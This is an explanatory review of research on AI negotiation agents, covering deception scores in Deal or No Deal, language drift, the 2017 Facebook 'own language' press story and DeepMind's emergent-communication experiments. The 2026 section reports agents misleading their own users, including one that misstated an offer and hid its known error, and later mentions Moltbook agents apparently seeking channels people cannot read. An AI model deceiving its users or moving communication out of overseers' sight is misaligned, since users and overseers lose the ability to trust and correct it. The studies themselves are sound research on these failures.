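One of the four tasks was Deal or No Deal, with a pool of three books, two hats and one ball. In the others, a seller described a house, a nutritionist gave advice and a charity worker asked for a donation. Abdulhai and colleagues changed the scoring of the item game slightly, making the values of one book, one hat and one ball add up to 10, so the whole pool could be worth anywhere from 10 to 30 points to a player. An item could still be worthless to one player but not to both. The models reached a deal in 99.8% of 3,372 conversations.

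Whether the game encouraged deception depends on the measure. A language-model judge labelled about 40% of the game's messages deceptive, the highest share of the four tasks, but the game's average belief misalignment, 0.36, was the lowest. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the low score to models playing poorly and replying literally. Alternatively, many of the messages labelled deceptive may have failed to mislead the listener.

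They also varied the instructions. In one condition the models got only the rules, and in the other three they were also told to lie, to be honest about their preferences, or to maximise their points "at all costs". The table gives belief misalignment for the seven models with scores under all four conditions.

| Model | Rules only | Told to lie | Told to be honest | Told to maximise points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
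| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Telling the models to be honest raised every model's score, on average by as much as telling them to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models may overcorrect, much as people who try to suppress a thought end up having it more. A simpler explanation is that the score in this game depends largely on something other than lying, such as how well the listener works out point values from a conversation. Whatever the reason, the measure is a poor guide to lying in this game, even if it tracks human ratings across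 the four tasks, because it gives the same average for models told to lie and models told to be honest.

Belief misalignment in Deal or No Deal rose for six of the seven models in the table when they were told to maximise their points, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that this instruction markedly reduced it.

Their best-known figure, a 77.6% reduction in deception, comes from the house task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that penalised belief misalignment, and it scored 0.11 for deception, compared with 0.49 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned version. Its task reward was 0.40, against 0.53 for the Instruct model, which they describe as no significant sacrifice. They give no result for the trained model in Deal or No Deal.

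Even for houses, the percentage is hard to interpret. The raw scores ran from about −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that changed none of the buyer's beliefs would score about 0.67, and a lower score would mean the buyer ended up better informed. The trained model would still be more informative than the comparison model, but "77.6% less deceptive" would be inaccurate because zero on this scale doesn't mean zero deception.

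### Concealment and false reports in 2026

In October 2026, Pan and colleagues tested newer models on Deal or No Deal in a study comparing agents with and without a user to consult. In their version, one player values books, hats and balls at 1, 3 and 1, and the other at 2, 1 and 2. Every item is worth something to both players, so neither can feign interest in a worthless one.

The study also does not report how often agents concealed or misstated their values. The prompts told agents that knew their values to keep the exact numbers private unless disclosing them helped their strategy, so an agent that withheld them was following instructions. The language model that judged the transcripts checked for other kinds of misconduct, including invented deadlines, false reports about offers and promises outside the rules.

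It did look for one related tactic, which Pan and colleagues call preference hardening, where an agent presents something its user would merely like as a fixed requirement. Like feigned interest, this overstates how much a player wants something. In one negotiation, the user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told its partner that the target was "non-negotiable". Across all seven games, the share of negotiations with preference hardening rose from 2.9% without a user to 17.4% with one. The tactic had almost no relation to payouts, with a median correlation of 0.08, and they treat it as a legitimate part of bargaining.

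In the clearest case of a false belief in their item game, an agent misled its own user. The partner proposed that the user take both hats, worth 6 points. The agent reported the offer as both hats and the ball, worth 7, and the user approved. The agent then identified the mistake in its private notes, which the researchers logged, and wrote that it should be corrected. But when it asked for final consent, it told the user that it had negotiated for the ball and that the system was asking to confirm a different split. The user refused. Agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of negotiations across the seven games, and this didn't improve payouts either.

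Other 2026 studies measure dishonesty in negotiations with different rules. In *PieArena*, which includes job offers, licensing deals and price haggling, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, while xAI's models had rates in the single or low double digits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports much lower rates in a supply-chain game where the buyer is one of two types and the seller doesn't know which. High-type buyers posed as the other type at an average rate of 4.0% per negotiation, and low-type buyers at 1.4%. Part of the difference must be due to what was counted, since posing as the other type is only one kind of lie. The researchers call the supply-chain results exploratory, and they had not checked the language model that produced the labels against human annotators.

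None of these studies compares agents before and after training for points, the most important comparison for testing the 2017 claim. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) makes that comparison for agents haggling over grocery prices. A language model rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even at a cost to oneself), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Before training, agents that knew both sides' price limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when their partners knew only their own, so they misled more often than they told outright lies. Even so, the less informed partners took between 58% and 70% of the available gains, because the informed agents conceded towards their partners' ambitious opening offers.

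After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximize profit, the agents made better deals and became less honest. This supports the general idea behind Facebook's claim, that training for a good score can make an agent more deceptive without anyone asking for it. It doesn't show that agents learn to feign interest in worthless items, because these agents negotiated only over a single price.

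## Language drift, and the story that Facebook shut down agents with their own language

Language drift happens when an agent's messages move away from ordinary human usage as it trains for reward. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe how an agent that first learns from human text typically loses its original grammar and word meanings slowly as it trains to complete a task. Facebook's researchers ran into this problem in 2017 and had a remedy by the time they announced their results in June. About six weeks later, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut its agents down for inventing a language.

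### Why the messages left English

Nothing in the formula for Facebook's reward training rewards agents for using English. English still has some indirect value if the partner was trained on human dialogues and then kept fixed, because such a partner responds most predictably to sentences like those it has seen.

That value disappears when both agents learn. Suppose that, by chance, A writes "hat hat" in a game where two hats would score well for it, and B enters the matching split. Training then makes A more likely to write the phrase and B more likely to treat it as a request for two hats. Neither agent scores higher by going back to "I'd like two hats", and over thousands of games many such accidents can move their language away from English.

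Freezing B stops it from adapting to A's odd phrases, but Yarats and Lewis note that A can still earn high rewards with strings of words that make no sense to people, because B was never trained on such strings. Facebook therefore also mixed in imitation updates. Despite both measures, Lewis's slides still listed divergence from human language as a drawback of reward training, along with sensitivity to the training settings.

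### How far Facebook's agents drifted

Lewis and colleagues published no measurements for the version in which both agents learned. They did measure the four agents that they tested on people. One measure was perplexity, which shows how well a network predicts the words that people wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(w_t | earlier words, g))

Here N is the number of words, w_t is the word at position t, and g stands for the pool and the agent's values. A perplexity of 5 means the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. For the other measure, the researchers took 2,083 different human messages from the test dialogues and measured how highly each agent ranked complete human turns among them. Lower numbers on both measures mean more human-like language, and a random ordering would give an average rank of about 1,042.

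| Agent | Perplexity | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 5.47 | 521.8 |
| Reward training | 5.86 | 517.6 |
| Rollouts | not reported | 844.1 |
| Reward training and rollouts | not reported | 859.8 |

Reward training raised perplexity slightly but did not worsen rank. The reward-trained network gave each human word about 7% less probability than the imitation network did, or about 40% less for a whole message of average length.

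Rollouts had a much larger effect on rank, but they only change which of the network's candidate messages the agent sends, so its English should be about as good as before. This is good evidence for Lewis and colleagues' caveat about these figures, that divergence from human messages may reflect different strategic decisions rather than worse language.

Neither measure directly assesses the quality of the agents' writing. Yarats and Lewis later had people rate their partners' language from 1 to 5 in 1,415 negotiations. An agent similar to Facebook's 2017 design scored 3.56 after imitation, 3.52 after reward training and 3.43 with rollouts, while people scored 3.85. Reward training seems to have done little harm to the agents' English when the remedies were in place, and the drift that made the news came from experiments without them.

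### Saying "deal" and then making a counter-offer

A message can be good English and still depart from human usage. For example, the combined agent opened some counter-offers with "I agree" or "Deal". Yarats and Lewis give an example in which one agent offers two hats and the other replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

They found this behaviour only in agents that used rollouts, which suggests how it arises. Suppose an agent is considering a demand worth 9 points. If it states the demand plainly, the demand succeeds in three of five simulated conversations and the other two end in a split worth 4 points, so the average is 7. If opening with "Deal" makes the simulated partner less likely to keep bargaining, and the demand succeeds in four of the five, the average is 8, so the agent sends that version. Imitation updates can't prevent this, because the agent chooses its message during play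 and every candidate may be an ordinary sentence.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls this kind of problem pragmatic drift, as distinct from structural and semantic drift. In pragmatic drift, people interpret a message differently from the way the speaker assumes they will. The researchers detect it by comparing how well a person understands the messages with how well a listener trained with the speaker does. Facebook's combined agent shows a similar gap, since it reached deals far more often with the imitation agent than with people. But people also turned down demands they understood, so the gap can't be used to measure misunderstanding.

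### The press story of summer 2017

The phrase "own language" came from Facebook's announcement of 14 June 2017. Facebook explained that it had frozen one agent because two learning agents "developed their own language for negotiating", and that it had trained the other agent to produce humanlike language at the same time.

A few days later, Adrienne LaFrance printed a sample of the drifted messages in The Atlantic. Nextgov also ran the article, as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). An agent labelled Bob writes lines such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other agent, Alice, answers "balls have zero to me", with "to me" repeated eight times. Over six turns each, Alice's message hardly changes, while the number of times Bob writes "i" goes up and down.

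It's unclear how much of this meant anything. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine Fast Co. Design that agents invent codewords, and that repeating "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. Kahn translates one of Bob's lines as a claim to three items, with everything else going to Alice (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026). A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes ended in deals.

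Those deals show that the agents could coordinate, but two agents trained together might also do so by habit, for example if one always took the hats. The sample appeared without the item pool, the values or the final split, so readers cannot check Kahn's translation. Some of the repetition may have meant nothing. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that reward training without constraints tends to make agents' word choices repetitive.

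Kahn also describes the private language as the most efficient way for the agents to negotiate. There is little evidence for this. Facebook's reward formula had no bonus for short messages, and Alice's messages are about twenty words long, compared with an average of 7.6 in the human dialogues.

The linguist Mark Liberman discussed the sample in the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. He accepted the word "language" in the loose sense that programmers use in "machine language". He doubted that the messages had the word and sentence structure of a human language, though he said there was too little information to tell. The messages reminded him of what Google Translate produced from nonsense input.

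*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces how the story grew. On 14 July, Fast Co. Design published an article on whether researchers should stop AI from inventing languages. It described the missing reward for English as a programming mistake and reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened human civilization, and later that month he and Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed about this. Between 30 July and 1 August, several outlets reported that Facebook had shut down its AI.

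The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) was one of these reports. The newspaper later amended it to stress that the researchers had abandoned the experiment because the programs weren't doing the work required, not out of fear.

Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some early experiments, the team had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, and after thousands of conversations the agents were using words in ways that people wouldn't. He said the team wanted agents that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and used established techniques to keep the English correct. He called the drift neither important nor particularly surprising, and said there had been no panic and no shutdown of the project. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) quotes a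 post in which Batra wrote that, by the standard of the headlines, researchers shut down AI every time they stop a job on a computer.

So Facebook did end some training runs because of the language. The reports were wrong about its motive and about the project, which continued. Facebook released the code in June, and Lewis and colleagues presented the paper in September. The reports also got the timing wrong, since the June announcement had already described the fix that they presented weeks later as an emergency measure. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Co. Design article, told Sneha that he also understood that Facebook had reprogrammed the agents, though he supposed this probably involved switching them off for a moment.

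The episode came up again in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, appeared to ask for channels that people couldn't read. Kahn points out that the causes were probably different. Facebook's agents drifted because of the rewards they received in training. The Moltbook agents had finished training and were more likely imitating human writing, which includes science fiction and, as Batra noted, news coverage of his 2017 experiment.

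### Choosing what to say before choosing the words

In Facebook's 2017 design, the same parameters determined an agent's strategy and its English, so a reward for good bargaining could change both.

Yarats and Lewis avoided this by having their network choose one of 50 codes before writing each message. The probability of a message is then

p(message) = Σ_z p(message | z, conversation) · p(z | conversation, pool, values)

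where z is the code. The second factor chooses what the message should achieve, and the first puts it into words without seeing the agent's values. Reward training adjusts only the second.

The codes have no meaning at the start. For each human message, the training procedure picks the code that best predicts the next message and the likely deal. Messages with the same effect therefore tend to share a code even if their words differ. In a pool with two books, one hat and two balls, for example, "i want the hat" shares a code with a longer message that asks for the hat and offers everything else. Messages that differ by a single word can get different codes, because changing "one" to "two" can change the deal.

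In 1,000 games between the new agent and one with no codes, 60% of the new agent's distinct messages did not appear in the training data, compared with 18% of the other agent's. The new agent sent stock replies such as "deal" or "ok" 245 times, compared with 815 times for the other. However, it contradicted itself more often, in 23 messages compared with 11, for example by saying that it needed the hat and then offering it.

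People rated the new agent's language slightly higher than the 2017 design's at every stage: 3.68 after imitation, 3.60 after reward training and 3.55 with rollouts. But reward training lowered its rating by 0.08 points and the older design's by only 0.04. Yarats and Lewis give no margins of error, and differences this small may be noise. The new agent started with a higher rating, but the ratings don't show that it kept its English better during reward training. Perplexity measurements are stronger evidence that it did. When reward training could adjust every parameter, agents reached high scores only with poor language. When it could adjust only the choice of code, scores rose and the language stayed close to human.

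He et al. built a three-part agent whose moves a person can read. A parser uses hand-written rules to turn each incoming message into one of fewer than ten kinds of coarse dialogue act, such as "propose" with a list of items, or "insist" if the offer is the same as before. A manager, the only part that learns from reward, picks the next act. A generator then looks up human messages that performed the same act in a similar context and fills in the new items.

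They trained both this agent and the word-based one with several different rewards. The self-interested agents were rewarded for their own points and lost one point if they reached no deal, while the "fairness" agents were trained to make the two scores equal.

| Agent | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Score (own, partner's) | Deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 4.6 | 5.5, 5.3 | 78% |
| Imitation, words | 3.8 | 4.7, 5.0 | 70% |
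| Imitation, acts | 3.2 | 5.2, 5.0 | 67% |
| Acts with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2, 5.2 | 72% |
| Self-interested reward, words | 1.7 | 2.9, 1.8 | 33% |
| Self-interested reward, acts | 2.8 | 3.3, 2.3 | 38% |
| Fairness reward, words | 3.2 | 5.7, 5.9 | 79% |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.5 | 4.2, 5.4 | 77% |

Comparing the two self-interested agents suggests that dialogue acts help a good deal, but the comparison favors dialogue acts because the word-based agent was trained without Facebook's imitation updates. The word-based agent trained for fairness also lacked those updates, yet people rated it 3.2 for human-likeness, nearly twice as high as the self-interested version. He and colleagues explain that most of its offers were reasonable and people accepted them at once, so the conversations seemed natural.

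The ratings therefore reflect behaviour as well as English. People judged whether their partner had shown "reasonable human behavior", and a partner that never compromises can get a low rating even if its English is flawless.

The most human-like agent in the table was not trained with rewards. It learned from people which kind of act to choose next, and hand-written rules filled in the items. The rules kept an estimate of the partner's values, and when the two sides disagreed, the agent gave up the item that mattered least to it relative to its partner. It also took an item it believed was worthless to the partner.

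### Later remedies, and drift in written reasoning

Hand-written acts have to be designed for each new game. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, had the network learn its own set of acts from human dialogues, and again applied the reward only to the choice of act. This also makes it easier to work out which choices deserve credit, because a player in an average Deal or No Deal conversation writes about 25 words but takes only three or four turns. They report that this method learned better strategies than rewarding individual words, without making the messages incomprehensible.

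Zhao and colleagues also proposed a fairer way to compare agents. For each limit on perplexity, they plot the highest reward an agent reached during training while staying within that limit. An agent that gains reward only by abandoning human language then shows a low reward under strict limits.

Other researchers kept rewarding the words but added constraints. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* used a translation game, in which the intended meaning is known at every step. Rewarding messages for sounding like natural English reduced the drift somewhat, but didn't keep the words tied to their meanings. An agent can write fluently and still use "hat" to mean a ball, so the researchers added a constraint on meaning. Lu and colleagues instead repeatedly copy the agent, train the copy on the task, and then train the original to imitate the copy's messages. In their tests, this reduced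 drift and improved performance on the task.

By 2026 the same concern had reached the reasoning that large language models write out before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, P is the distribution of what people would write, and D_KL is a standard measure of how badly π predicts text drawn from P. They prove that drift can grow without limit when training rewards only correct answers, but stays below a fixed bound when a model learns by imitation. This is a more general form of Batra's remark in 2017 that the agents had no reward for sticking to English.

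Their definition is closely related to the perplexity Facebook reported. For the same human text, the logarithm of perplexity equals this kind of drift per word plus a constant, so the rise in perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86 is an increase in drift of about 0.07 per word. Drift and perplexity also share a weakness as measures of bad English. A model that always gave one fluent, correct answer would score extremely high on both, because it would give almost no probability to anything else people might write.

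That weakness matters for another of their theorems, which states that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem doesn't establish how much reward a readable model must lose in practice, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that some tasks may require only a small drift. In their experiments, models drifted more under reward training than under imitation when the task required reasoning that the original model couldn't do. Training runs that began with the same model and data drifted in different ways, much as two negotiating agents can develop conventions that only they share. In self-play between language models, drift can appear as a shrinking vocabulary rather than as gibberish.

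## DeepMind's 2018 agents: talk used by prosocial pairs and ignored by self-interested ones

The agents that Cao and colleagues presented in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, didn't learn from human dialogues, so they had no human language to drift away from. The symbols they could send had no meaning until the agents found a use for them. Pairs with a prosocial reward learned to use the symbols and reached 99% of the highest possible joint score. Pairs with a self-interested reward mostly sent strings of one repeated symbol and scored about the same as pairs that couldn't communicate.

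### Learning the game from nothing

The items in this version are peppers, cherries and strawberries, and a pool holds between zero and five of each. Each agent's private values are random whole numbers from 0 to 10, with at least one above zero. The pool may be worth much more to one agent than to the other, whereas in Facebook's version its total value is the same for both.

Agent A acts on odd turns and agent B on even ones. On its turn, an agent either accepts its partner's latest proposal, which ends the game, or writes a new proposal listing the items it would take for itself. Both agents score zero if the turns run out or if one accepts a proposal for more items than the pool holds.

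The random limit on turns is between 4 and 10 and averages about 7. Cao and colleagues first tried a fixed limit of ten, which let A hold out until turn 9 and then ask for nearly the whole pool. With a random limit, an agent that holds out risks ending with no deal.

The agents could have a proposal channel, a talk channel, both or neither. The talk channel carried messages of up to six symbols from a set of eleven. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but their partners couldn't see them. An accepted proposal still determined the split, so a partner who accepted got whatever was left over without knowing in advance what that would be.

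Each agent is a neural network that reads the pool, its own values and its partner's latest message and proposal. From a combined summary of these, separate components decide whether to accept, which symbols to send and how many of each item to request. Training increases the quantity

E[R_i] + λ H(π_i)

where E[R_i] is agent i's expected reward and π_i is its policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to its possible actions. H is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the agent's choices are more varied, and λ sets how much this counts. The second term keeps an agent experimenting instead of settling early on one message or proposal.

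Both agents in a pair learned at the same time, using REINFORCE, the algorithm Facebook had used. The self-interested pairs trained on 64 million games (500,000 batches of 128), compared with 4,086 negotiations in Facebook's reward training. The researchers ran the training from 20 random starting points and tested the pairs on games they hadn't trained on.

### Joint scores with and without talk

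For each combination of reward and channel, the table shows the average joint score, as a fraction of the highest possible, and how many turns the games lasted.

| | Proposals only | Talk only | Both channels | No channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interested: joint score | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Self-interested: turns | 3.55 | 5.36 | 3.43 | 3.00 |
| Prosocial: joint score | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
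| Prosocial: turns | 3.10 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.27 |

Self-interested pairs did well when they could see each other's proposals, with each agent getting a little over half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Both agents also made concessions. The first agent's final score was below the value of its opening proposal by 0.24 of the pool's total value to that agent, and the second agent's was below by 0.18. The joint value of the proposals rose as the games went on, which suggests the agents learned something about each other's values from the offers.

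Talk did not improve the scores of self-interested pairs. They scored 0.75 with talk only, slightly less than in silence, but the difference was small relative to the standard deviation of 0.22 in both conditions. Cao and colleagues report that in talk-only games one agent took everything, and that the winning agent kept changing during training. In silent games, B took nearly everything, according to the description of these training curves in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021).

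A rough calculation shows why the two scores are so similar. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an item is worth 5 points on average to one agent, and the higher of two agents' values averages about 6.8. Giving the whole pool to either agent yields about 73% of the maximum joint score, so scores of 0.75 and 0.77 are about what a pair would get without negotiating.

More surprisingly, the prosocial pairs scored 0.95 in silence, without seeing any message or proposal from each other. Cao and colleagues included the silent condition because they suspected a simple rule might do well, such as one agent taking every item that is worth anything to it. By the same arithmetic, that rule would earn about 80% of the maximum. A better rule is for A to take only the items it values at 6 or more and leave the rest to B. This yields about 6.4 points per item, or 93% of the maximum, without A knowing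 anything about B's values. B can improve the result slightly by refusing when its own values are extreme and making its own proposal. The silent games lasted 2.27 turns on average, so B must usually have accepted A's first proposal unseen.

Prosocial pairs already scored 0.95 without talk, so talk could add only a little. It raised their score to 0.99, closing most of the remaining gap, and at least three quarters of the games with talk reached the maximum (to two decimal places). Changing the reward had a larger effect. Without talk, replacing the self-interested reward with the prosocial one raised the joint score by 0.18, over four times as much as talk did for prosocial pairs.

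With a random turn limit, prosocial pairs that saw each other's proposals scored 0.93, slightly worse than pairs that saw nothing. With a fixed limit of ten turns, pairs that saw proposals scored 0.96 and pairs that talked scored 0.95, so the advantage of talk depended on the random limit. Cao and colleagues think that prosocial agents were slowly turning proposals into a code for their values, much as bridge players use bids to describe their cards. That takes several turns, and a game with a random limit may end too soon.

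Pairs with both talk and proposals scored 0.92. They could have matched the pairs with talk alone by ignoring the proposals, so the shortfall must come from the training rather than the game. The researchers suspect that the agents became stuck relying on proposals, which have meaning from the start, before their symbols had acquired any.

ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017) is an unfinished attempt to reproduce the experiment from the version submitted to the conference. Its prosocial pairs scored about 0.83 with talk only, 0.91 with proposals, 0.96 with both channels and at least 0.90 in silence, a different ranking that puts talk alone last. These figures come from very few training runs and no separate test games, so they are much weaker evidence than Cao and colleagues' 20 runs. They do show that training settings matter a lot, since self-interested pairs with both channels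 scored about 0.25 with one setting for how much the agents experiment and at least 0.80 with a lower one.

### What the messages contained

Higher scores suggest that the prosocial agents were exchanging information. To find out what it was, Cao and colleagues first counted the symbols in the messages. In the prosocial pairs, A's messages carried no information, while B used many symbols and combinations. B used a few of these very often and most rarely, as people do with words. In the self-interested pairs, most messages repeated a single symbol whatever the pool contained.

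They then trained a classifier, a separate network, to predict each agent's values and the proposal that ended the game from the pool and all the messages. The table gives the share of individual numbers it predicted correctly. In the last column, the classifier's only input was the pool.

| Agents | A's values | B's values | Accepted proposal | Accepted proposal, from the pool only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
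| Self-interested | 21% | 25% | 94% | 94% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% | 17% | not applicable |

(Guessing among eleven equally likely values would be right only 9% of the time, so a chance level of 20% suggests that the values in these games weren't quite evenly spread.)

For self-interested pairs, the classifier's accuracy in predicting proposals was 94% with or without the messages. Those agents asked for everything on each turn, so anyone who knew the pool could predict the proposal. For prosocial pairs, adding the messages raised the accuracy from 57% to 80%.

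The agents in a prosocial pair divided the work between a speaker and a listener, though nobody assigned these roles. B described its values, and A compared them with its own and proposed the best split. The average of 3.71 turns fits a sequence in which A opens with an empty message, B describes its values on turn 2, A proposes on turn 3 and B accepts on turn 4. Reversing the roles would have saved a turn, because A could have described its values on turn 1 and accepted B's proposal on turn 3, but the reward didn't depend on speed.

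One message can easily convey B's values. There are 1,330 possible sets of three values, and a sequence of three symbols, each chosen from eleven, is enough to tell them apart. A proposal can take at most 216 forms, too few to distinguish every set. A also doesn't need to know B's exact values. It only has to judge whether an item is worth more to B than to itself, so the pairs could come close to the maximum even if the messages were somewhat vague.

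The classifier shows that B's messages contained information, but it doesn't show that A used it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or intends to do, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver believes or does. Cao and colleagues' evidence for listening is indirect. Prosocial pairs scored higher with talk than without it, which is hard to explain if A ignored B's messages. A more direct test would swap B's message for one from another game and check whether A's proposal changes.

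### Two negotiations, turn by turn

Cao and colleagues printed one negotiation from each kind of pair. The prosocial pair could communicate only through the talk channel, and was dividing four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 1, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 9, while agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10.

A sent the symbol 3 six times and made a proposal, hidden from B, to take the cherries and the strawberry. B didn't accept. It sent the symbols 6, 6, 6, 4, 7 and 4 and made its own hidden proposal to take the peppers and the strawberry. A sent the six 3s again but now proposed to take only the cherries, and B accepted. A scored 5 × 7 = 35 and B scored 4 × 7 + 10 = 38. The total of 73 is the highest possible, because every item went to the agent that valued it more.

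A's first proposal was already nearly as good. It would have given A 44 points and B 28, a total of 72, so the exchange gained the pair one point. A gave up the strawberry, which was worth 9 to A and 10 to B. A self-interested agent would have had no reason to do so.

According to Cao and colleagues, A adjusted its proposal in response to B's message. That's plausible, but A could also have learned something from B's refusal of the first proposal. B's hidden proposal on turn 2 would have produced the same split, so A could have reached that split by accepting the proposal without seeing it.

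The self-interested pair had only the proposal channel and negotiated over five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A valued these at 8, 7 and 1, and B at 8, 3 and 2. A opened by asking for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries. The pool held only one strawberry, so if B had accepted, both would have scored zero. The agents choose the number of each item separately, and the rules don't block an impossible request. The table gives the three valid proposals that followed.

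| Proposal | What A would get | A's score | B's score | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's on turn 2 | 1 pepper, 3 cherries, 1 strawberry | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| A's on turn 3 | 3 peppers, 4 cherries | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| B's on turn 4, accepted | 1 pepper, 4 cherries, 1 strawberry | 37 | 35 | 72 |

Cao and colleagues present this as an example of compromise. B did concede a cherry between its two proposals. On turn 3, A appeared to concede but only stopped asking for strawberries, three of which didn't exist. It made its real concession at the end, when it accepted 37 points after asking for 52.

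The maximum joint score for this pool is 77. The agents lost four points because B kept a cherry that was worth more to A, and one because A kept the strawberry, which was worth more to B. The deal is still Pareto-optimal, because moving the two items would lower one agent's score by at least a point, and there are no small items left to make up the loss. A prosocial pair would have moved them anyway to raise the joint score.

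### One agent among ten partners

In all these games, each agent played only with the partner it had trained with. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* raises this as a problem for most such experiments, because it is then unclear whether the agents have learned a general skill in communicating or have only adjusted to each other. Cao and colleagues went beyond fixed pairs by training a central agent with a community of ten others, of which either one or five were prosocial and the rest self-interested. They picked a partner at random for each batch of games, and both agents learned from the results. In some runs, the central agent also received a label that identified its partner.

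They tested the central agent only with the prosocial members of the community, again partners it had trained with. The next table shows the share of its own maximum score that a self-interested central agent obtained, first without name tags and then with them.

| Prosocial partners | Central agent's position | Proposals only | Talk only | Both channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 | first | 0.81, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.87, 0.97 |
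| 1 of 10 | second | 0.76, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 1.00 |
| 5 of 10 | first | 0.82, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| 5 of 10 | second | 0.88, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.88, 1.00 |

Name tags helped the self-interested agent take almost everything from prosocial partners. Without them, it has to treat every partner much the same, and at least half of its partners will refuse a greedy proposal. Once it can recognise a prosocial partner, it can safely demand the whole pool. The partner's reward includes the points it gives away, so even a split that leaves it no items is better for it than no deal.

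Cao and colleagues write that tags improved the self-interested agent's results uniformly, but tags made no difference when talk was the only channel, because the agent was already taking 97% to 100% without them. Its partners couldn't see its proposals, which probably explains why it could take so much without a tag.

The central agent also learned to tell prosocial partners from self-interested ones from their play alone. When the researchers plotted what it had learned about each partner's name, the two types formed separate clusters.

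*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in a repeated version of the game with public values and no talk. Agents trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards did well with each other but poorly against self-interested ones.

Name tags had mixed effects for a prosocial central agent. Its joint score ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across all the settings, and was highest when it moved first and had five prosocial partners, talk as the only channel, and no name tags. This was the only setting in which the community used its symbols to pass on information. Cao and colleagues suspect that an agent that can recognise prosocial partners by name can do fairly well without listening to them, and so may never learn to listen.

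The gain from this code was small, since the same setting scored 0.97 with tags and no code. Two settings with tags scored 0.96 and 0.97, above the 0.95 that silent prosocial pairs had reached, although the researchers write that only agents without tags beat that score.

It's also unclear how far the community shared one code. Cao and colleagues ranked pairs of neighbouring symbols by how often each partner used them with the central agent, then compared the rankings. The correlations lay between −0.22 and 0.27, so partners favoured quite different symbol pairs. But this measures only how often they used each pair, not what it meant. Since the central agent had no tags, it could only follow its partners if their codes were compatible or if it could tell from the messages who was sending them.

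### Whether language needs cooperation

Cao and colleagues take their results as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They cite research on the evolution of language that proposes the same hypothesis. They also cite Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk, which they read as predicting that two agents won't communicate once their interests differ enough.

The experiments support only the narrower claim that self-interested pairs didn't develop a code under this training method. The reward formula can give the partner's points any weight, but the researchers tried only zero and full weight. The results therefore don't show whether an agent that counts its partner's points at half weight would learn to talk.

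Self-interested agents could communicate, since they reached 0.87 by exchanging proposals. But proposals, unlike strings of symbols, are binding and have a meaning from the start. The agents may have ignored talk because they couldn't trust it, or because two agents that are both still learning find it hard to build a code from nothing. Giving them non-binding messages with fixed meanings could separate these explanations, but this wasn't among the four conditions Cao and colleagues tested. Noukhovitch and colleagues later failed to reproduce the talk-only result, and argue that one agent did better by keeping its partner uninformed.

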